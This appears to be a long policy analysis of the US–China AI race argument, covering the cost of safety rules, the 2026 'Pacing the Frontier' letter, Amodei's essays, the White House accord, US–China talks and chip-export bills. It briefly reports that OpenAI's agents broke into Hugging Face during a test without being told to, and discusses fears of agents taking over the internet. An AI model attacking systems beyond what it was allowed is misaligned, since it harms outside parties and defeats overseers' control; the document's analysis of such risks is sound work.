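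The analyst finds that China is about six or seven months behind the United States but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. Chinese developers save effort by following American ones, partly through distillation, in which they put millions of questions to an American model and train their own on the answers. They also copy techniques that American developers have shown to work, and buy training data for much less a few months after it first goes on sale. Theft and published research help them too.

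The 13-month estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese developers, even counting what Chinese developers rent abroad. IFP calculated that this advantage should give American developers a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

Sixteen is four doublings, so these figures imply that each doubling of compute is roughly equivalent to three and a quarter months. 80,000 Hours says that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or about 6.5 months, which matches IFP's estimate. By the same rough rule, American developers who gave up half their compute would lose a little over three months of their lead.

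The 13-month figure is the least certain part of the calculation, because nobody has observed Chinese developers working without American models to learn from. American companies are now trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that companies can hide a model's reasoning more easily than the code it writes, and Chinese developers can test that code and learn from it. If the safeguards work, the lead should grow over the next year or two even if American developers work no faster.

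### What do safety rules cost?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worries about superintelligence and wants the United States to stay ahead of China, tried to estimate the cost of the rules that campaigners were seeking. His Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. Their requirements include testing models for dangerous abilities.

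He estimated that the testing would cost about $25 million per model, based on the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1 per cent to the training cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise that to perhaps 1 per cent, and he guessed that outside audits and location tracking for chips might add another 1 per cent. An American developer able to train a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large. By the rule of thumb from IFP's figures, that would shorten the American lead by about three days.

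Alexander guessed at training costs before GPT-6 came out. But even if the rules cost ten times as much as he thought, they would shorten the US lead by about a month.

Abiri also argues that a well-designed rule can speed up development. He points out that the median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Britain's financial regulator cut approval times by 40 per cent for firms that tested new products under its supervision. These examples show that regulators can work faster, but not that a company with rules develops products faster than one without them. Abiri accepts that a bad rule can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

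Some safety rules could help the United States keep its lead. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tracking chips would make it harder to smuggle them to China.

### A worked illustration

The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast, based on an assumed lead of 6.5 months and a single measure that applies only to American developers. The remaining lead is 6.5 months minus the progress Chinese developers make while American developers make none.

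| Measure | Chinese developers' speed | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | Full | About 6.5 months |
| 30-day test before release | Full | At least 5.5 months |
| Six-month halt | Half | 3.5 months |
| Six-month halt | Full | 0.5 months |

The 30-day test sets the developer back a whole month only if it stops all other work during the test. In practice, its researchers would keep building the next model, so it would lose less time. Testing every new model this way would then delay each release by a month, but the delays would not accumulate from one model to the next.

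If American developers halted for six months, Chinese developers might keep close to full speed, because they could still learn from every American model already on the market, including ones far better than their own. Progress would get harder once they caught up, since they would have no leader to follow and about one sixteenth as much compute as American developers. The United States could therefore lose most of its lead in a short halt without China pulling far ahead. A halt of several years would be much riskier, because China could use the time to build more chips.

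If American companies kept new models private for six more months while continuing their research, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk's analyst therefore thinks the true gap in capabilities would probably hold and might widen. Limits on compute, or on using AI to automate AI research, would reduce the lead more but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

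### Would China slow down too?

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including a security assessment that companies must pass before offering certain services to the public. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* calls these rules "quite heavy-handed". Citing the paper, Abiri writes that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. That is as long as the halt in the illustration, though Baidu could continue its research during the delay.

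Chinese officials have also made the rules less burdensome. They dropped a general licensing requirement from the 2023 draft and approved more than 40 models in the six months to January 2024. The rules mainly aim to control political content, so they are not evidence that Beijing would slow its developers to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Alexander suggests that visible American caution might strengthen Chinese officials who want more safety, but he has no evidence that it has.

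The assumption that China would not slow down is therefore reasonable if only American developers halt. It is a much weaker argument against a treaty that both countries could verify, which is what most campaigners for a pause want.

### Could the United States regain a lost lead?

So far, developers who were behind have kept up. Abiri cites figures from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. But the gap in time can stay the same while the gap in scores shrinks. Almost two years after DeepSeek's success, Chinese models were still about six months behind.

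That record makes Brose's claim hard to apply to the present. Chinese developers have been behind throughout, with far less compute, yet the gap has not become impossible to close. American developers who fell behind would have more compute to catch up with. They could also download many of the leading Chinese models, although Chinese companies that took the lead might stop releasing them.

Brose could reply that self-improvement has not yet gone far enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* lists the conditions for a permanent lead, including that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He accepts that AI might at some point make such a lead possible. Anthropic told investors years ago that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later rounds of development. It is too early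 to judge that prediction, but by late 2026 Chinese developers were still close behind.

Brose's argument would be strongest against a halt during very rapid AI self-improvement, when a month might bring as much progress as years normally would. But developers would also understand their newest systems least at that point, and campaigners would most want them to stop.

### Would being first make the country safer?

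A lead of a few months can be valuable in cybersecurity. Hindustan Times reports that the National Security Agency has been using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in American military networks, and that a former official compared giving it up to "unilateral disarmament". If China will have a comparable model about six months later, American defenders have about that long to repair the weaknesses they find. But a rule requiring developers to test a model before selling it to the public need not stop the agency from using it early.

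Harvard economist Jason Furman thinks the very best model will matter to fewer and fewer people. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, he compares frontier models to faster and faster cars. A top speed of 500 miles an hour matters to a racing driver, and the best model matters in cybersecurity and some research, but most people can manage with much less.

Abiri argues that developing AI without safeguards makes the country less safe, because dangerous abilities spread to rivals within months while the risks remain. The risks he describes are cyberattacks and disinformation now, biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody controls. A supporter of the race argument could answer that those abilities will spread anyway once China develops them.

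A more basic disagreement is about whether the makers of the first superintelligence could control it. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect it to bring dominance assume that they could. If they can't, the country that builds it first gains nothing and may start a disaster for everyone. Brose's argument gives no reason to think that control will be easy, so it cannot by itself show that a safety test isn't worth the delay.

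### Which demands does the argument apply to?

The race argument is a serious objection to a long halt that binds only American developers. It is a weaker objection to large cuts in compute, including a lasting national moratorium on data centres. It hardly applies to publishing safety plans, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers or hiring auditors. It also hardly applies to short tests before release, unless regulators let them drag on.

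Usage restrictions, such as Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, don't slow the building of models. Pentagon officials can still argue that the restrictions make the US military slower than China's to adopt AI. To support this, they would need to show what a particular restriction prevented the military from doing. The size of the US lead in models isn't evidence either way.

Chip exports could affect the lead more than any of the safety laws. Alexander cites an IFP estimate that one proposal to sell advanced chips to China would have cut American compute from 10–30 times China's to about twice. By the rule of thumb above, that would shorten the lead by at least seven months. Yet Sacks, who said that every month counted, also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. His supporters argue that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology,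 but that means accepting a smaller lead now for a later benefit. Anyone who accepts that trade can't reject a safety rule merely because it would shorten the lead by a few days.

### Why has no lead been large enough?

American officials who have opposed new AI rules describe the size of the country's lead differently. Sacks called it a matter of months. Trump has said that the United States is "leading China by a lot", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States must keep its lead. Officials can argue against safety rules either way, by saying that a small lead leaves no time for them or that a large lead is the result of not having them.

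Zilan Qian, who studies AI regulation at the research institute GovAI, heard several people in Washington say that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable about slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei has come closest to a rule, writing that any slowdown is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". But he also wanted that lead to be "as large as possible", and did not say how large it must be before it would be safe to use some of it.

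Qian attributes this more to anxiety than to measurements. When people hear that China's models are months behind, they point to its engineers, electricity or data and conclude that it is about to catch up. She considers most of these advantages exaggerated or of little use at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two thirds of it, and Chinese developers are short of advanced chips rather than power. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

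Some of the worry is about things other than a lead in models. A hawkish article in the Daily Caller (2025) argues that the contest with China is "not a race, where moving fastest matters", but a fight in which size matters. Someone who holds that view might want more factories and wider use of AI, and another six months' lead in chatbots would not reassure them. But a 30-day safety test would do little to hold back factories.

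Amodei's limit would allow more safety measures than his opponents usually admit. With a 6.5-month lead, developers could follow every reporting and testing rule in the state laws passed so far and still have most of that lead left for a pause.

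## What happened when AI companies themselves asked to slow down?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had told them to attack it. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. By the end of the month, executives who had spent years warning about China were asking Washington to help slow AI down. Politicians soon cited the race with China to argue against them.

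### The July letter

On 28 July employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI that does AI research. The statement had 1,134 signatories that day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 the next. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

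The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", though they were not yet asking to slow down. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Lobbyists had long treated that pressure as a reason to reject rules, but the signatories thought it was why governments should find a way to slow everyone down together.

Employee support for the open letter varied between companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz also noticed that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was missing.

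OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees at these two companies therefore risked much less by signing than the Google staff who had opposed military contracts. The statement is better evidence of what managers were willing to say in public than of employees' power over them.

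Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement was too mild. It began by describing a dramatically better future as "not guaranteed", which he found a strange way to describe a dispute among experts over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20 per cent or above 90 per cent. Mowshowitz agreed that the sentence was weak but thought vaguer wording had attracted more signatures.

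### Amodei's essay and the China limit

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers should slow down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

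Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models show how AI can go wrong, so he thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic promised to give evaluators this access whether or not its rivals did. Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones if they could verify it. He wrote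 that pacing did not mean halting training.

Competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, so Amodei also asked the government for an exception that would let companies be more cautious. Five years earlier, the technology industry's lobbyists had cited China to oppose stricter antitrust laws.

But he said developers in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise the Chinese projects would pull ahead. He expected those projects to ignore safety risks and, if they avoided disaster, to give China the means to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He said he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world". Anthropic had already published a paper arguing that democracies must lead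 in AI.

Amodei was still making the race argument, but he thought the United States could give up part of its lead for safety. Some analysts think it could give up quite a lot. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) both conclude that the country could slow down without losing its lead.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's reasoning incomplete. A small advantage in models does not become military dominance without factories, minerals, engineers and supply chains. Bauschard also points to a contradiction between Amodei's warning that people could lose control of advanced AI and his assumption, when writing about China, that such systems would obey the Chinese government. A very large American lead might also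 frighten Beijing into acting, perhaps against Taiwan, before the lead became permanent.

### Who agreed and who did not

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. A day later he wrote that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. OpenAI had already paused some training of its newest models for about two weeks that summer. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", although his company was absent from the July letter. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that a slower pace was necessary, and that Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors. Nadella added that a handful of companies must not control AI.

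Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering a year earlier, again questioned Amodei's motives.

People who wanted stricter rules also objected. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but did not think the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown that binds everybody. However, Amodei had also asked governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier developer, including his own, which a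 company would be unlikely to do if it only wanted an excuse to write its own rules.

### The political reply

President Trump said no. On 14 September, two days after the essay, he posted attacks on AI's critics. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) summarises his position as a refusal to risk the country's lead over China. On 26 September, the day after he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

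Some commentators also thought falling behind was the greater danger. Leavy (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Trump's instincts were often correct and that he was right to say whoever won AI would win.

Critics had usually answered the race argument by saying that it was convenient for the companies, but that answer doesn't work against a president who is refusing what the companies asked for. After Trump refused, any developer could still slow down by itself or admit evaluators. He mainly withheld the government support that Amodei thought developers needed to slow down together without breaking antitrust law. Without that support, a cautious company would still lose customers to a less cautious one.

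### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". (Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his officials now say "super intelligence" or SI instead.) The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

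The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor would break no law, though the president might demand an explanation. None of the reported terms limits how fast companies may develop models, and the Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

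Amodei got a version of the outside scrutiny he wanted, and more companies agreed to it than had volunteered. An auditor may see much less than an evaluator working inside the company every day, so the value of the promise depends on details that each company can largely decide. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

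### Talks with China

The White House announced on 25 September that the United States and China had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. It said they would hold another exchange by November and create a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council confirmed this the next day in nearly the same words, but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

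In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries would keep competing and should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The alerts will be useful only if companies tell their own governments about incidents quickly.

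Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Rediff also quotes a more general account from the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

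Nine months earlier, Trump's administration had blacklisted Anthropic for keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The agreement with Xi is looser on autonomy than Anthropic's limits, since Bessent said it ruled out autonomy only for "major" military actions. Pentagon officials could also say they had objected to a company setting the limit, and that a president may set one. Still, Trump accepted in principle a restriction on military AI that the United States would share with its main rival.

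*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the talks did not settle the countries' disputes over AI chips and export controls. Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) reported that Trump told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

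### How it looks from China

American newspapers mostly presented Trump and Amodei as opponents. In China, the state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper reflects official views and had an obvious reason to object, but its reading has some basis in what Amodei wrote. Trump says openly that he wants to win, but Amodei also wants to preserve the American lead, and he would have democracies agree on limits among themselves whether or not China joined.

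Xi had made a broader complaint in July, saying that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He has also offered developing countries open-source models and help building their own systems. The offer benefits China too, since its companies make many of the leading open models.

If Chinese officials think that both American camps want to stay ahead, they have little reason to slow their own developers when Americans propose it. That would make a treaty harder to negotiate, and without a treaty Amodei's limit allows a slowdown of only a few months.

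### Amodei's second essay

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, after Democrats had won control of Congress. It proposes five principles for legislation, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give evaluators the same access as employees. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent unrestrained AI self-improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. Amodei had earlier asked companies to coordinate and was now asking lawmakers for rules, but Trump could veto any bill that Congress passed before 2029.

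Amodei still ruled out a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disagreed on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead would allow, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. His group would have the United States pause research as soon as possible to show Beijing that it was serious, then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The group therefore accepts something like Amodei's limit as a last resort, even though it wants a pause now.

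### Who makes the race argument now?

In 2018 a chief executive had to bring up China himself when senators questioned him, but by the autumn of 2026 the president was bringing it up to refuse a request from the industry. Officials now argue that any slowdown risks defeat by China, while several of the best-known developers have given up this absolute version of the argument. It would be awkward for Altman or Amodei to make it to a legislator.

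Companies and investors haven't abandoned the argument about China, though. Transformer recalled that Marc Andreessen once wrote, in an essay against safety regulation, that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk of AI. He is still a main funder of Leading the Future. Amodei's version of the argument has more influence over safety campaigners than Trump's because he shares their fears. Anyone who proposes a halt longer than the American lead has to answer both men's arguments.

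Trump has also made it harder to defend his own claim that China would ignore any limit on AI, because his Treasury secretary is announcing a limit that Xi has accepted.

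## How have campaigners answered the race argument, and with what result?

In September 2026, days after Amodei's call to slow down, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that he supported guardrails but that Congress could not impose a moratorium. If it rushed to regulate AI, he said, "we will lose the race to China", according to KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Some campaigners have answered that China is not running the same race, others that uncontrolled AI would endanger any country that built it, and others that Washington and Beijing could agree to stop. Campaigners have come closest to a new federal law by attacking companies that warn about China while selling it chips. But that campaign asks Congress to be tougher on China, and campaigners disagree about whether this helps them.

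### Denying that there is a race

Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against data centres, argues that American companies are trying to build AGI while Chinese developers concentrate on robots and products with AI built in. In *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026), it says the two countries are therefore heading for "different finish lines", and Americans do not need giant data centres to beat China. The group says AI for robots takes much less computing power.

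Chan (2026), the Brookings scholar who calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", gave the first part of this argument some support when he testified to the House committee on China that Chinese policymakers' goal was "not to achieve AGI". However, hearing that China is ahead in robots will not reassure a legislator who worries about drones and factories. Food & Water Watch also says that the latest Chinese model outperforms the leading American ones. Most estimates contradict this, and anyone who believed it would have more reason to worry about falling behind.

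The AI Now Institute focuses more on who benefits from the race argument. It argued in 2025 that companies had gone beyond using the race to avoid regulation and now also used it to obtain investment and subsidies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried at a January 2026 hearing that talk of winning the AI race was already losing its impact. But the same article called it routine for Brett Guthrie, who chairs the committee that handles much technology legislation, to say that the country was in an arms race with China. Critics have made talk of a race sound stale to some people in Congress, but they have not persuaded congressional leaders to drop it.

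### Uncontrolled AI as the security threat

Other campaigners accept that national security matters but say that the developers are endangering it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, accused its report of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that people could almost certainly control AGI. Tegmark wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" instead, systems that strengthen industry, science and defence under human control. The institute later published a study in which Anthony Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If he is right, the country that wins the race would gain no power from it, so even a government that fears China has reason not to compete.

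ControlAI, a group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, answers the accusation of disloyalty by accusing the companies of the same thing. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour complain that American developers publish important techniques, release models that anyone can download, protect their systems badly, and train employees who then leave for Chinese firms. They point out that nobody would let Lockheed Martin publish critical details of the F-35. They also cite a *New Yorker* report that Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's early days, suggested making money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another.

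This argument could backfire on campaigners. Officials who come to see AI models as weapons might respond with secrecy and closer military control, which would make it harder for outside researchers to check whether the models are safe.

ControlAI has published more about its results than most groups. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, says a team of fewer than 15 people persuaded more than 110 British legislators to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. About half of the legislators it briefed later supported the campaign. The group says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where Tegmark, Aguirre and Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), testified. By March 2026 one of its British supporters had proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to recognise superintelligent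 AI as a national security threat.

These are the group's own figures, and none of the results is a law. A legislator risks little by signing a statement. British legislators may also find it easier to sign because few people expect Britain to win a race with China.

In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025 and helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. Some Republicans already share its worry. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a meeting at which Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" as it raced. One panellist replied that he did not think AI would kill everyone. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, used the fear of losing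 the race as a reason to act, telling the same meeting that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored the security problems.

### An agreement with China

PauseAI, which organises protests for a halt to advanced AI, addresses China in its FAQ. According to Astral Codex Ten, it wants an international pause enforced by a treaty that China would also have to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement applies to every country, so supporting it does not require accepting that America should stop alone.

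Scientists have tried to show that people in the United States and China can agree on limits to AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese researchers in the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The proposal does not bind their governments, but officials who want a treaty could start from its text.

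Any treaty would also need a way to catch cheating. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) proposes a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Bourgon discussed tracking chips, limiting the size of training runs and inspecting sites. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so inspectors who knew where the chips were could check whether anyone was using too many together. Under Leahy and Alfour's proposal, an agreement would take effect only after enough countries had joined, so no country would have to stop first and hope the others followed.

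A limit on chips would become less reliable over time. Leahy and Alfour say that training a model like GPT-2, which may originally have cost about $43,000, now costs about $73. They use this to argue against data centre bans, but it also means that treaty inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit as developers learned to do more with fewer chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Leahy and Alfour would punish violators with export controls and sanctions, and say that countries have a right to defend themselves against anyone who pursues superintelligence. That provision might deter cheating, but a government acting on faulty intelligence could start a war.

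Bernie Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi would negotiate a pause when they met in September 2026. They did not, but they agreed to hold talks on AI. Campaigners cannot claim much credit, because by then the developers themselves were asking for help to slow down. But critics who are told that Beijing will never discuss limits can now point to these talks.

On 23 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would pause without waiting for China, so Johnson's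 objection applies to this bill more than to PauseAI's treaty. Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass Congress.

### Selling chips to the rival

In December 2025 David Sacks defended Trump's plan to override state AI laws, saying those laws would let China "race ahead". The same week, the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. In BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025), a Bloomberg columnist wrote that China was "a useful bogeyman" until technology companies wanted to sell there. The chip announcement came just before a House committee discussed the danger of Chinese AI, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Bipartisan outrage after Trump greenlights Nvidia chips to China*.

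Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, had already organised opposition to an earlier sale. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s* describes a 2025 letter in which 20 national security experts and former officials opposed exports of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip. Signatories included Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass. In April 2026 the advocacy group asked for a halt to exports of advanced chips after the White House accused China of copying American models, according to Defense One's *Experts call for halt of AI chip exports to China* (2026).

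80,000 Hours argues that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers. Amazon has said it won't have enough computing power to meet customers' demand this year or next, so a chip that doesn't go to China usually goes to an American buyer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that China is "nanoseconds behind" while arguing for selling it more chips.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. Tencent has a deal to use top chips from Oracle, OpenAI's partner in Stargate. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew suitcases full of hard drives to Malaysia, where they had rented servers, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. OpenAI has threatened to move its business abroad if the US government did not support it enough, according to the AI Now Institute.

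Pointing out the inconsistency did not work at first. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before Nvidia sold them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the 2025 defence bill. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat him.

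A year later, both parties were backing three bills.

| Bill | What it would do | Sponsors include |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese firms' use of chips in foreign data centres | Jim Banks (Republican), Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported chips to have location tracking or inventory monitoring | Bill Huizenga (Republican), Bill Foster (Democrat) |
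| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Pete Ricketts (Republican) |

On 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put all three in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened the Match Act to let equipment makers service restricted machines with American permission. Nvidia had also begun to make concessions, announcing that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, although an industry group it belonged to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

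A scandal helped the bills. In November Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom US intelligence reportedly believed to be a Chinese spy, an allegation Beijing rejected. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that sponsors cited the affair when they demanded action. But the AI Overwatch Act had wide support before the affair became public. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

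Safety campaigners share the credit with politicians who simply want to weaken China. The bills would also cost Nvidia and its suppliers much more than they would cost frontier developers, which would face less Chinese competition. None of the three would require OpenAI to test any models. Campaigners for a treaty would still gain something from the Chip Security Act, because treaty inspectors would need to know where chips are.

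### Alliances with conservatives

Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House adviser, spoke one after the other on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a meeting of nearly 300 people in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organised it around a list of principles, including that humans must remain in charge of AI and that companies should answer for the harm it does. Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, Stan reported in *Hit the brakes* (2026).

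Bannon is useful to safety campaigners because few people would accuse him of being soft on China. "We're not doomers," he said, but he refused to give technology leaders "carte blanche". Sanders wanted a treaty with Xi, whereas Bannon wanted to curb any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China and "take all Chinese nationals out of the labs". These measures would make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to discuss safety and would send skilled researchers to China, the rival he wants to defeat.

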